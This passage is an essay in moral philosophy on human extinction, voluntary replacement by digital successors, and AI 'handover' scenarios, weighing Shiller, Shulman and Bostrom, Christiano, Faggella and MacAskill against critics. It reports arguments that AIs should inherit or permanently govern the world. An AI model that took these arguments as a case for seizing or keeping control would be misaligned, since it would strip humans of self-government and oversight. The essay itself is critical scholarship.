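Under broader definitions, humanity could survive without the human species. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Finneron-Burns's narrower definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing.

| Case | All living *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom's definition | Finneron-Burns's definition |
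|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Stupid Virus | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Hell on Earth | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Descendants evolve into a new species | Ends | Survives | Unclear |
| Uploads replace everyone | Ends | Survives | Ends |

The new species is a difficult case for anyone who cares about human bodies. Suppose people in the gentle decline edit their children's genes a little in every generation, until their descendants could no longer have children with us. No human parent ever raises a child who seems like a member of another species. Bostrom thinks such a change needn't be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would agree, and concludes that they don't really care about the species. It is less clear how her own definition applies here. She uses "humans" to mean *Homo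 sapiens*, which suggests that humanity would end, but the altered descendants would still have bodies much like ours.

She does offer a reason to care about bodies. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or machines write symphonies may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Altered descendants could share in that kinship if they remembered us and thought of us as their ancestors. This kinship explains why humans would object to being displaced, but it doesn't obviously give anyone who doesn't feel it a reason to object.

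How we define extinction can't settle how bad a change would be. Bostrom doesn't count Last Man Standing as extinction, but he still regards a small population living in misery as an existential catastrophe. It also seems odd to tell the billions of people in Hell on Earth that humanity has ended, when we could simply say that it has survived in a terrible state. But anyone who objects to the end of humanity should say which of these things they want to keep, because the gentle decline threatens all of them, while genetic change may threaten only the species.

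### What people say about extinction

Psychologists later tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare his three outcomes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. It used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

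The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One repeated the basic question about people, and another asked about zebras. In a third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived. The last said survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, in which people were much happier than today. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students.

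| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The figures show how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him on the basic question. But when participants learned that the future would be very good, large majorities in all three groups agreed with him. In a smaller group whose most important cause was reducing existential risk, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 95 per cent did in the version with the very good future.

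Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The sterility version supports this in Britain, where removing the deaths doubled the proportion who found extinction uniquely bad. The increase in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. The version with the very good future is harder to interpret, because participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. That loss may have moved some of them more than the lost happiness did. Participants in a separate US study were also lukewarm about whether a new happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

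People who didn't find extinction uniquely bad could still have thought it terrible. In that separate study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 to 70 per cent of respondents in each of two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within the next 100 years bad, while 21 to 27 per cent said it was neither good nor bad and fewer than 10 per cent called it good. These surveys didn't repeat the comparison between 80 per cent of people dying and everyone dying.

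Most participants had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so their answers may not apply to a gentle decline. But when Coleman and colleagues asked about painless extinction, participants on average still thought it would be bad, though less bad than a painful one. An equivalence theorist could agree if the painless extinction cut people's lives short. But many participants seem to have been concerned about more than the harm to those who would die, because the reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the dying.

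## Whether successors could make up for the loss

The gentle decline ends with nobody left. Suppose instead that the machines looking after the last few old people are conscious, enjoy their lives and plan to carry on. Somebody would still play jazz, although nobody would need the cancer research. Some philosophers think that, with the right successors, the end of humans could even be an improvement. Their argument goes roughly like this:

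1. Moral status doesn't depend on a being's species or on what it is made of.
2. Successors could have better lives than humans while using fewer resources.
3. It is better for resources to support more lives, or better ones.

If all three premises are true, replacing humans could make the world better. Of the test futures without humans, only the one with flourishing successors fits the argument, because machines that feel nothing and workers who only toil don't have better lives than ours.

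### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that people will learn to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, able to fall in love, write novels and wonder why they exist. It also assumes that engineers could fairly easily leave out our worst traits. We age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured ancestors who survived and had children, whether or not they were happy.

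Most people accept that we shouldn't make ourselves slightly richer by doing enormous damage to future generations, for example through pollution. But pollution raises the same puzzle as the woman who doesn't wait to conceive, because a cleaner policy would lead to different people being born. Shiller infers that polluting is wrong because it leads to a future with less well-being than we could have brought about. If so, we have the same kind of reason to bring about a much better future whenever we would sacrifice comparatively little, even if different beings live in it. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

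One could reply that polluters do wrong by leaving people in bad conditions, which parents who have an ordinary, healthy child don't do. Shiller also argues that if future harms counted and future benefits didn't, we would have to reject almost every large policy, since nearly all harm somebody eventually. That shows that benefits must count for something, though they could still count for less than harms.

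Shiller concludes that once people can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. His proposal involves no killing or coercion. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, as in the gentle decline, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller says this would be the good and decent thing for our species to do, but he leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it and accepts that people may have a right to have children anyway.

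An alternative is to use technology to improve humans. Shiller expects this to be harder than building artificial minds from scratch, because our bodies weren't designed to be easy to fix, and even a perfected human would need farmland and somewhere to live. He also doesn't think we need our present imperfections to make life worthwhile. Even if a good life includes some obstacles, it is very unlikely that we already have the ideal amount. Engineers could give artificial minds a few weaknesses if these turned out to be good for them.

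In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all other animal life too, since life in the wild involves so much suffering. The reasoning is the same, so a good objection to replacing other animals would probably apply to replacing humans as well.

### How much well-being the same energy could support

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue in detail for the second premise. They call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier used the term "utility monster" for a creature that gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

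Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. They could copy themselves quickly, need few resources to run, think faster, spend more of their time happy, feel more intense pleasure, have desires that are stronger or easier to satisfy, achieve and understand more, or be a more efficient size. Some of these advantages count only on particular theories of well-being. For example, an engineer could build a mind whose only wish was for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars, and it would have everything it wanted, but few people would envy it.

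The argument about intense pleasure is more persuasive. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, and someone designing successors could correct the imbalance.

A low cost of living matters on almost any theory. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Ten minds for twelve months makes 120 months of life instead of one. On those figures, the energy that supports 8 billion people could support 960 billion digital minds. How much well-being this would produce depends on how good their lives were:

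| A month of digital life | Well-being from the same energy (humans = 1) |
|---|---|
| Twice as good as a human month | 240 |
| Equally good | 120 |
| A tenth as good | 12 |
| Feels like nothing | 0 |
| A tenth as bad as a human month is good | −12 |

The figure of 120 is only an illustration, and Hanson's 1994 estimates for uploads would make it 1,600. Running the minds faster wouldn't change the ratios much. Doubling a mind's speed takes about twice the hardware, at least up to a point, so the same energy supports about the same amount of experience. But speed lets one mind fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. That matters to people who think that we should improve existing lives but that we have no reason to add new ones.

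*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for failing to distinguish better-off individuals from larger populations. Suppose a digital month is a tenth as good as a human one. Total well-being is then 12 times as high, but each digital life is worse than ours. A total utilitarian would still prefer the digital minds, but Shiller's thesis doesn't support that preference, because it requires significantly better lives. Someone may therefore accept the third premise when successors would have better lives but reject it when there would only be more of them.

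### Doubts about whether successors would be conscious

If the successors feel nothing, the second premise is false no matter how little energy they use. *Digital Minds* notes that conscious designs may turn out to have little commercial value. If so, companies might never build them in large numbers.

Shiller's basic reply, much like Hanson's point about uploads, is that if an artificial brain acted just as we do, we would be under considerable pressure to believe that it feels as we do. He admits that this doesn't settle whether it does, and calls it very reasonable to think we could never know. But he warns opponents against relying on this doubt alone, since a better theory of consciousness could remove it and leave them with no other objection.

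A total utilitarian might favour replacement without waiting for a better theory of consciousness. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the digital minds are conscious and have lives as good as ours, and they otherwise feel nothing, their expected well-being is still 12 times that of the humans they replace. Even a 1 per cent chance would be enough to favour replacement. But it seems reckless to give up the world to machines that almost certainly feel nothing. The calculation also ignores the chance that the minds would be miserable. If they were just as likely to be miserable as happy, and to the same degree, their expected well-being would be zero, and it would be better to keep the humans.

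People can also put off the decision, which matters because a mistaken replacement would be permanent. If a century of research could settle whether machines feel anything, waiting would use up a hundred years of a future that might last for millions.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk emphatically agreed that he was pro-human. He could have accepted that digital life would matter as much as human life and still preferred humans, just as a mother can feed her own child before a stranger's without believing that the stranger's child matters less.

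Shulman and Bostrom point out that most states are already more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But they caution that people have often used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups and abusing animals. They also doubt that loyalty would always favour humans, because someone who works with an AI every day may have closer ties to it than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

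The comparison with racism is fair if humans deny existing minds what they need to live. It is much weaker if humans keep having children and never create the minds, because then there is nobody to mistreat. Shulman and Bostrom report an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that such beings would have so strong a claim on what we own that we have a reason not to create them.

That claim could be ruinous even if we don't assume utilitarianism. Bostrom warned that minds that can copy themselves freely could bankrupt a minimum income scheme. If a government tried to make the money go further by spending it where it did the most good, it would pay for another year of life for a digital mind before another day for a human. Loyalty is therefore a better reason to be cautious about creating successors than to starve them once they exist.

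### Whether people are replaceable

Almost nobody thinks a hospital may let a patient die because the same money would pay for a happier person to be born and raised. Shiller would agree, which is why his plan lets everyone alive finish their lives. He applies the third premise only to future people, and not bringing someone into existence doesn't take a life away from them.

People might still object that humanity as a whole is a valuable thing that already exists and is worth conserving. Shiller asks what humans have that successors couldn't have too. He finds only naturalness, in the sense that nobody designed us, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to treat this as a great virtue. But people who share Cohen's conservative view want to keep humanity itself, even if something else could match its good qualities, so they don't need to name a quality that successors couldn't have.

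His better reply is that conserving humanity doesn't take many humans. If we want to keep our species for the sake of diversity, as we want to keep gorillas and giant pandas, a few small communities would be enough. At 120 digital minds per person, 8 million humans would take the place of 960 million digital minds, or 0.1 per cent of 960 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest an even more lopsided compromise, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian should find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything for themselves, because the digital minds would make the world so rich. The economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold for 0.01 per cent of it to equal today's entire economy.

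So even if all three premises are true, they give only a weak reason to do without the last humans. A strict total utilitarian would still want the 960 million extra minds because they would add a lot of happiness. But anyone with even modest doubts about total utilitarianism, or about whether the machines feel anything, should want to keep some people.

### Who would have to agree

Shiller's plan is voluntary, so it would work only if practically everybody agreed to let humans die out, and it would probably never be complete. A few groups like the Hutterites that kept having large families would be enough to keep our species going.

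Displacement by inefficiency could happen without anyone's agreement. Humans might disappear just as completely as in Shiller's plan, but his argument doesn't justify such displacement, because he rules out forcing extinction on people who don't want it and requires that they live out their lives in relative comfort.

People could also lose political control without agreeing to it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, proposes that wise AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. It responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that humans who stayed in charge might well deny rights to a far larger number of digital minds. If those minds got the vote, they could soon outnumber human voters, and humans would lose power under rules that most supporters of democracy already accept.

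That reply is reasonable as long as nobody can win an election by creating new voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. We would presumably want the same rule for humans if we could duplicate ourselves.

The successors can't consent in advance either. Shulman and Bostrom compare designing digital minds that willingly uphold human privileges to genetically engineering a child to have particular loyalties, which would disturb many people. The two cases may differ, though, because parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences.

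### Why winning is no evidence of merit

Bostrom rejects the argument, which skips the three premises, that machines deserve to inherit the Earth if they outcompete us. He gives the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but their victory wouldn't be good. He thinks few people would openly disagree, though some may vaguely defer to the natural order.

A few people in AI come close to the view that successors could make up for the loss of humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has described the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, an eminent AI researcher, who calls the succession to AI inevitable and says we shouldn't resist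 it. But the succession could be inevitable and still be bad.

The replacement argument depends on successors being efficient at producing welfare, but competition rewards efficiency at producing output. Shiller assumes that designers would choose traits for the sake of the minds that will have them, but designers competing in a market would choose whatever traits raise output.

### When an AI with other values would be good enough

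People may not get the chance to design successors as carefully as Shiller imagines. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when we should be content to hand the world to an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what people want. He calls such an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI.

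*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay on Christiano's proposal, starts with his distinction between whether an AI can suffer and whether its preferences are good. An AI might be blissfully happy while it turns every galaxy into paperclips, or feel nothing while it fills the galaxies with happy creatures. If a single AI controlled everything, its preferences would matter far more than how it felt.

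Sutton compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Christiano thinks AIs are more like powerful companies that are mostly indifferent to people. Children usually grow up to share many of our values because they share our biology and much of our experience, but an AI needn't share either. But companies aren't conscious, so Christiano's comparison could make us too callous towards AIs that are.

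Christiano also describes a strange way to find a good successor. We would simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then test whether its members were nice, and in particular whether they would hand their own world to another nice civilisation rather than risk extinction. If so, we would show them the real world and give them control of it. This follows the golden rule, since we would want the same treatment if we were in the simulation. The practical problems are enormous. Vast numbers of simulated creatures might suffer along the way, and a civilisation that suspected a test could pretend to be nice.

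Christiano still prefers an aligned AI, because it would leave people time to think before they did anything irreversible, and he treats a good successor as a possible Plan B. He roughly guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover about a quarter of the expected value we would lose by failing to align them, but added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* attributes much of the pessimism on this question to a stereotype of unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser or an AI with random desires. That may be right, but we can't learn what such AIs would want just by giving up the stereotype.

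The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) also see AI successors as a fallback, and propose preparing them in case runaway climate change or a pandemic destroys humanity. This is easier to defend than Shiller's plan, because a world with successors would only have to be better than an empty one.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler replies that the effort spent on creating successors as insurance against a catastrophe might do more good if it went into preventing the catastrophe. The insurance may also fail if the catastrophe is a rogue AI, which could try to take the successors' computers. If we had a friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors, it could presumably have protected us. But Erler accepts that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case.

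Erler mainly doubts Lavazza and Vilaça's suggestion that the successors needn't be conscious. Unconscious successors might have our memories, beliefs and aims, and on some theories of personal identity we would survive as them. But Erler asks how many of us would want extra years as something like a sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly, if nobody, including us, would ever be aware of it. Few would, so unconscious successors seem to be very poor insurance. Erler thinks the case for conscious successors is much stronger.

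### What would make a successor worthy

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. WIRED reported on a symposium about the idea in a June 2025 article, part of which the Center for Genetics and Society republished.

Faggella organised another symposium that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reported that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could spread it much further. By this standard, a worthy successor has to be conscious and create kinds of experience and value beyond us. Faggella also thinks some successions should be avoided, and he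 discussed them with Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter in January 2026.

Some of his guests set a much lower standard for successors. A researcher from a large AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But a machine can learn from millions of love letters without loving anybody, so even unconscious successors would meet that standard.

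Others in the discussion don't want a replacement at all. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York audience that AI should remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Carlsmith's answer doesn't require anyone to disappear. It became the title of an episode of Faggella's interview series The Trajectory, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*.

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans regardless of any cosmic standard. This is a good answer to the claim that humans ought to make way for something grander. It is less useful for comparing a world of humans with a world of successors, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too.

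*The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why successionist ideas spread. People who fear that AI will end humanity may find the prospect less dreadful if they think humans are cruel, stupid apes. This is probably true of some successionists, but a comforting belief can still be right, and attachment to our own species is comforting too.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects instead that the label is too narrow. It covers people who want newly built AIs to take over but leaves out those who hope to become the successors themselves by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because our biological species would give way to something else in either case. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical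 limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, so "pro-extinctionist" here describes what Torres expects such hopes to lead to, which may not be what Amodei wants.

The difference between the two groups also matters, although Torres gives them the same label. If uploading continues a person's life, a species could disappear without anybody dying, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction. Objections based on loyalty and consent would then be much weaker, because the successors would be our own friends and relatives, and they would have chosen the change.

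Some people hope that humans and posthumans will live side by side. Torres finds this totally implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and better uses for the resources we consume. We would again be displaced for being inefficient, but being useless wouldn't guarantee that outcome. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Posthumans who cared about us could support us with a tiny fraction of what they owned. Torres's prediction would probably come true only if hardly any of them cared, or if those who did lost their resources to those who didn't.

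## What a good future is taken to require

People who lived on a sliver of the posthumans' wealth might be as comfortable as the British royal family, with about as much say in government. Two observers could agree on every detail of that future and still disagree about whether it was good, because they want different things from a good future. Most verdicts about displacement rest on one or more of five standards:

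1. *Survival.* Humans continue to exist.
2. *Self-government.* Humans decide how they live and where their civilisation goes.
3. *Welfare.* Conscious beings have good lives.
4. *Reflection.* The values that shape the future are ones people would endorse after careful thought.
5. *Full use.* Resources do nearly as much good as they possibly could.

Hardly anybody cares about only one of these, but applying them separately makes it easier to see where they conflict.

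### Survival and self-government

Frick (2017) gives perhaps the best reason for this standard in *On the survival of humanity*, which is that humanity is valuable for its own sake. This reason doesn't weaken when someone else can use our resources more productively. Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning that they come from the attachments and projects of particular people, here the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually. If so, humans could reasonably insist on survival even though an impartial observer wouldn't.

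Survival alone can't be enough for a good future, because a Hell on Earth where everyone is wretched would meet that standard. Finneron-Burns also describes Frick's example of a world in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity is gone.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo also argues, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), that survival in comfort isn't enough. Teslo describes meeting someone at a big AI company who expected a superintelligent AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this but preferred it to everyone dying. People in San Francisco call this "handover". Teslo objects that it would make us the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation we no longer direct. It is hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity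 would have agreed to it.

Elon Musk has long expected superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors", according to *Being Against Handoverism*, a 2026 post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Humans in that position could have wonderful lives, but someone else would make decisions for them.

The best argument for self-government is that humans are entitled to govern themselves even if they are bad at it. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball points out that citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgment, and sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change this. Dario Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says we should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

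Scott Alexander defends some kinds of handover in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He compares the state to a service provider, and thinks that if robots can collect rubbish better than people, they might also legislate better. He imagines an election in which four human politicians run against an AI that is wiser than any of them, can't lie, and is closer to the voter's opinions. Voting for the AI looks like self-government, at least if voters can remove it four years later.

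The hardest case for self-government arises when a large majority freely votes to give the AI power forever, and everyone's life then goes well. Forbidding this would overrule the voters, but allowing it would leave their grandchildren without a vote. Teslo could reply that no generation may give away the next one's right to choose. This is a good reply, but it means self-government must limit what people may choose.

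Self-government also does little for anyone who can't vote. Many countries are democracies today, yet tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, as Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia*. A human democracy could treat digital minds just as badly.

### Welfare and reflection

Utilitarians care about welfare above everything else, and Shiller's case for replacement relies on this standard. The main reason to accept it is that a future has to be good for someone, and it's hard to say who that could be if nobody in it has a good life.

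Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Hedonists think only conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, while preference theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. This disagreement makes little practical difference now, because money, health and education usually help on all three theories.

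The choice of a theory of wellbeing could matter enormously to people who can design minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might say the same of a world full of novelists and mountaineers, because its resources could have supported happiness machines instead. For anyone who finds a future of happiness machines depressing, it is the hardest counterexample to judging a future by how good it feels.

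Someone who isn't sure which theory is right may care more about reflection. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that people who don't believe in moral facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a society that faces little risk of catastrophe, lets many moral views flourish, keeps its options open and makes major decisions thoughtfully.

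History gives a strong reason to want more reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments, and that even the victims often couldn't easily see that these were wrong. Many people think the present is just as bad in some other way. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality. These groups can't all be right about everything, but at least one of them is probably right that something terrible is happening now. The guest essay for Forethought on handing decisions to reflective AIs raises a similar worry, that less reflective AIs would lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century.

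Even careful people may never agree. After a lifetime of thought, an environmentalist might want most of the universe left as a nature reserve, while a utilitarian might want every barren planet turned into homes for happy minds. Each would think the other's ideal wasted nearly everything. A thoughtful sadist is an even harder case, because if reflection only makes his values more consistent, he could end up with a sophisticated defense of cruelty. One could reply that *ideal* reflection would cure him, but that requires some other standard for what counts as ideal.

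### Using resources as well as possible

Bostrom's complaint about wasted space, sunlight and matter appeals to full use, a requirement that total utilitarians also accept. The argument is that if one planet of good lives is worth having, a second seems worth about as much, since the first planet's existence doesn't reduce what is at stake for the people on the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value adds up, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible.

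The hardest counterexample is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, science is advancing, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Anyone who insists that a good future must make full use of resources has to call this an almost complete failure, even though it sounds like a triumph.

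### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. By "best feasible" they mean a future better than about 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, if it is above 0.9. Anyone who would rather have a future for certain than toss a fair coin between the best feasible future and extinction rates that future above 0.5.

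"Extinction" here means humans die out without leaving a morally valuable successor. Flourishing successors could therefore score close to 1, while unconscious successors would score 0.

On an easygoing view, many futures would be mostly great even if nobody tried especially hard to bring about the best one, while on a fussy view hardly any would. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an island. The island is small on a fussy view, but a crew that knew where the island was and wanted to go there could still reach it.

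Moorhouse and MacAskill use "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and freedom are more or less sufficient for a good future. Its supporters want people to be able to live as they choose, and don't much mind what they choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that an abundant, free society could still make serious mistakes without noticing. It might treat digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, or fill the galaxy with nearly identical lives. They also suspect that eutopia looks closer than it is, for the same reason that people expect a pay rise to make life nearly perfect, then want something else once they have it.

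Someone with a fussy view can give common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001 and still think it would be far better than the present and that we should be delighted to get it. The score compares a future only with the best feasible one, so a very low score doesn't mean the future is bad.

### When one flaw ruins the rest

One reason to be fussy is that value may depend on several factors multiplied together. Suppose these are happiness, freedom, diversity, knowledge and justice, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.5 on all five is worth

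0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent of the best. If value were the average of the five scores, the same future would get 50 per cent. A future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 would average 82 per cent but be worth only 10 per cent after multiplication.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a case where each of five factors independently takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is again worth about 3 per cent. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth only 3.4 per cent, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth 48 per cent. They compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression. That person's overall well-being may be closer to the average person's than to that of someone without any such problem.

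The result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one of them right would probably be better than average at the others. If a society's wisdom determined all five scores, so that they were always equal, the average future would be worth about 17 per cent. About 1 in 8 futures would be mostly great, compared with about 1 in 1,300 when the factors are independent.

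The number of factors matters too. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, argues that if the future depends on very many factors, we can make great improvements and still end up with almost nothing, because many others will still be wrong. The reply was that this may be true of 100 factors but not of five. With five factors each at 0.5, perfecting one doubles the value of the future to 6 per cent, and perfecting four raises it to 50 per cent.

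It also isn't clear that everything we value should be multiplied. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, because no amount of science or beauty makes up for the absence of anyone conscious. It is less plausible for diversity, because a world of free and happy clones might be a little dull but would surely be worth more than nothing. So the model explains well what is wrong with unconscious successors, but it is a less convincing reason to think that one flaw would ruin common-sense utopia.

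### Whether value has a ceiling

Another reason to be fussy is that value may have no upper limit. On a linear view, the simplest kind of unbounded view, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. A mostly great future would then have to use most of the galaxies we could reach in close to the best way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses may be much better than almost all the others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They suspect he was exaggerating, but they also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other kinds of mind might have even more intense experiences. This is thin evidence about the best use of a galaxy, but it suggests that a universe full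 of moderately happy minds could fall well short of the best.

On a bounded view, value has a ceiling. Suppose one common-sense utopia gets us 80 per cent of the way to that ceiling, and each further one closes 80 per cent of the remaining gap. Two would reach 96 per cent and three 99.2 per cent, so we would have little reason to care what happens in other galaxies.

To be easygoing, a view has to apply the ceiling to humanity's own contribution, not to the whole universe. The universe is vast and probably contains many alien civilisations, so if the ceiling applied to all of it, anything humans do would move us only a tiny distance along the curve. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a short distance, so doubling our contribution would roughly double the difference we made, just as on a linear view. Applying the ceiling only to humanity's contribution is a little odd, though, because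 another happy planet would then count for less if humans had already made many, but not if aliens had.

A bounded view also has to combine happiness and misery. One way is to give each its own curve and add the results. Once happiness is near its ceiling, more of it can't compensate for any misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if a civilisation spread to every star it could reach, and one part in 10^22 of its resources went to something bad, the bad things would amount to a whole star system's worth. On this view, that would be enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

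The alternative is to subtract misery from happiness first and apply the curve to what is left. This gives an easygoing view, but it has the strange implication that a million galaxies of happiness, a million galaxies of equally intense misery and one common-sense utopia would together score 80 per cent, the same as the utopia alone.

A commenter on the summary suggests multiplying average well-being by a function of population that rises more and more slowly, to avoid this. One extra utopia would barely change the average across two million galaxies, so it couldn't make that future good. The reply credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the basic idea and agrees that it solves this problem, but it still requires a ceiling on humanity's own contribution.

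Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct, mostly because such views have implausible consequences in extreme cases. But giving common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001 is implausible too, and they admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. Someone can reasonably keep an easygoing view if they are more confident that common-sense utopia would be close to ideal than they are about how to add up the value of millions of galaxies.

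### How the test futures compare

The five test futures do very differently on the five standards:

| Future | Survival | Self-government | Welfare | Reflection | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious successors | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Toiling successors | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Flourishing successors | Fails | Fails | Passes | Disputed | Passes unless one is very fussy |
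| A human enclave | Passes | Passes inside the enclave | Passes unless the total matters | Disputed | Fails |
| Shared flourishing | Passes | Depends on who decides | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |

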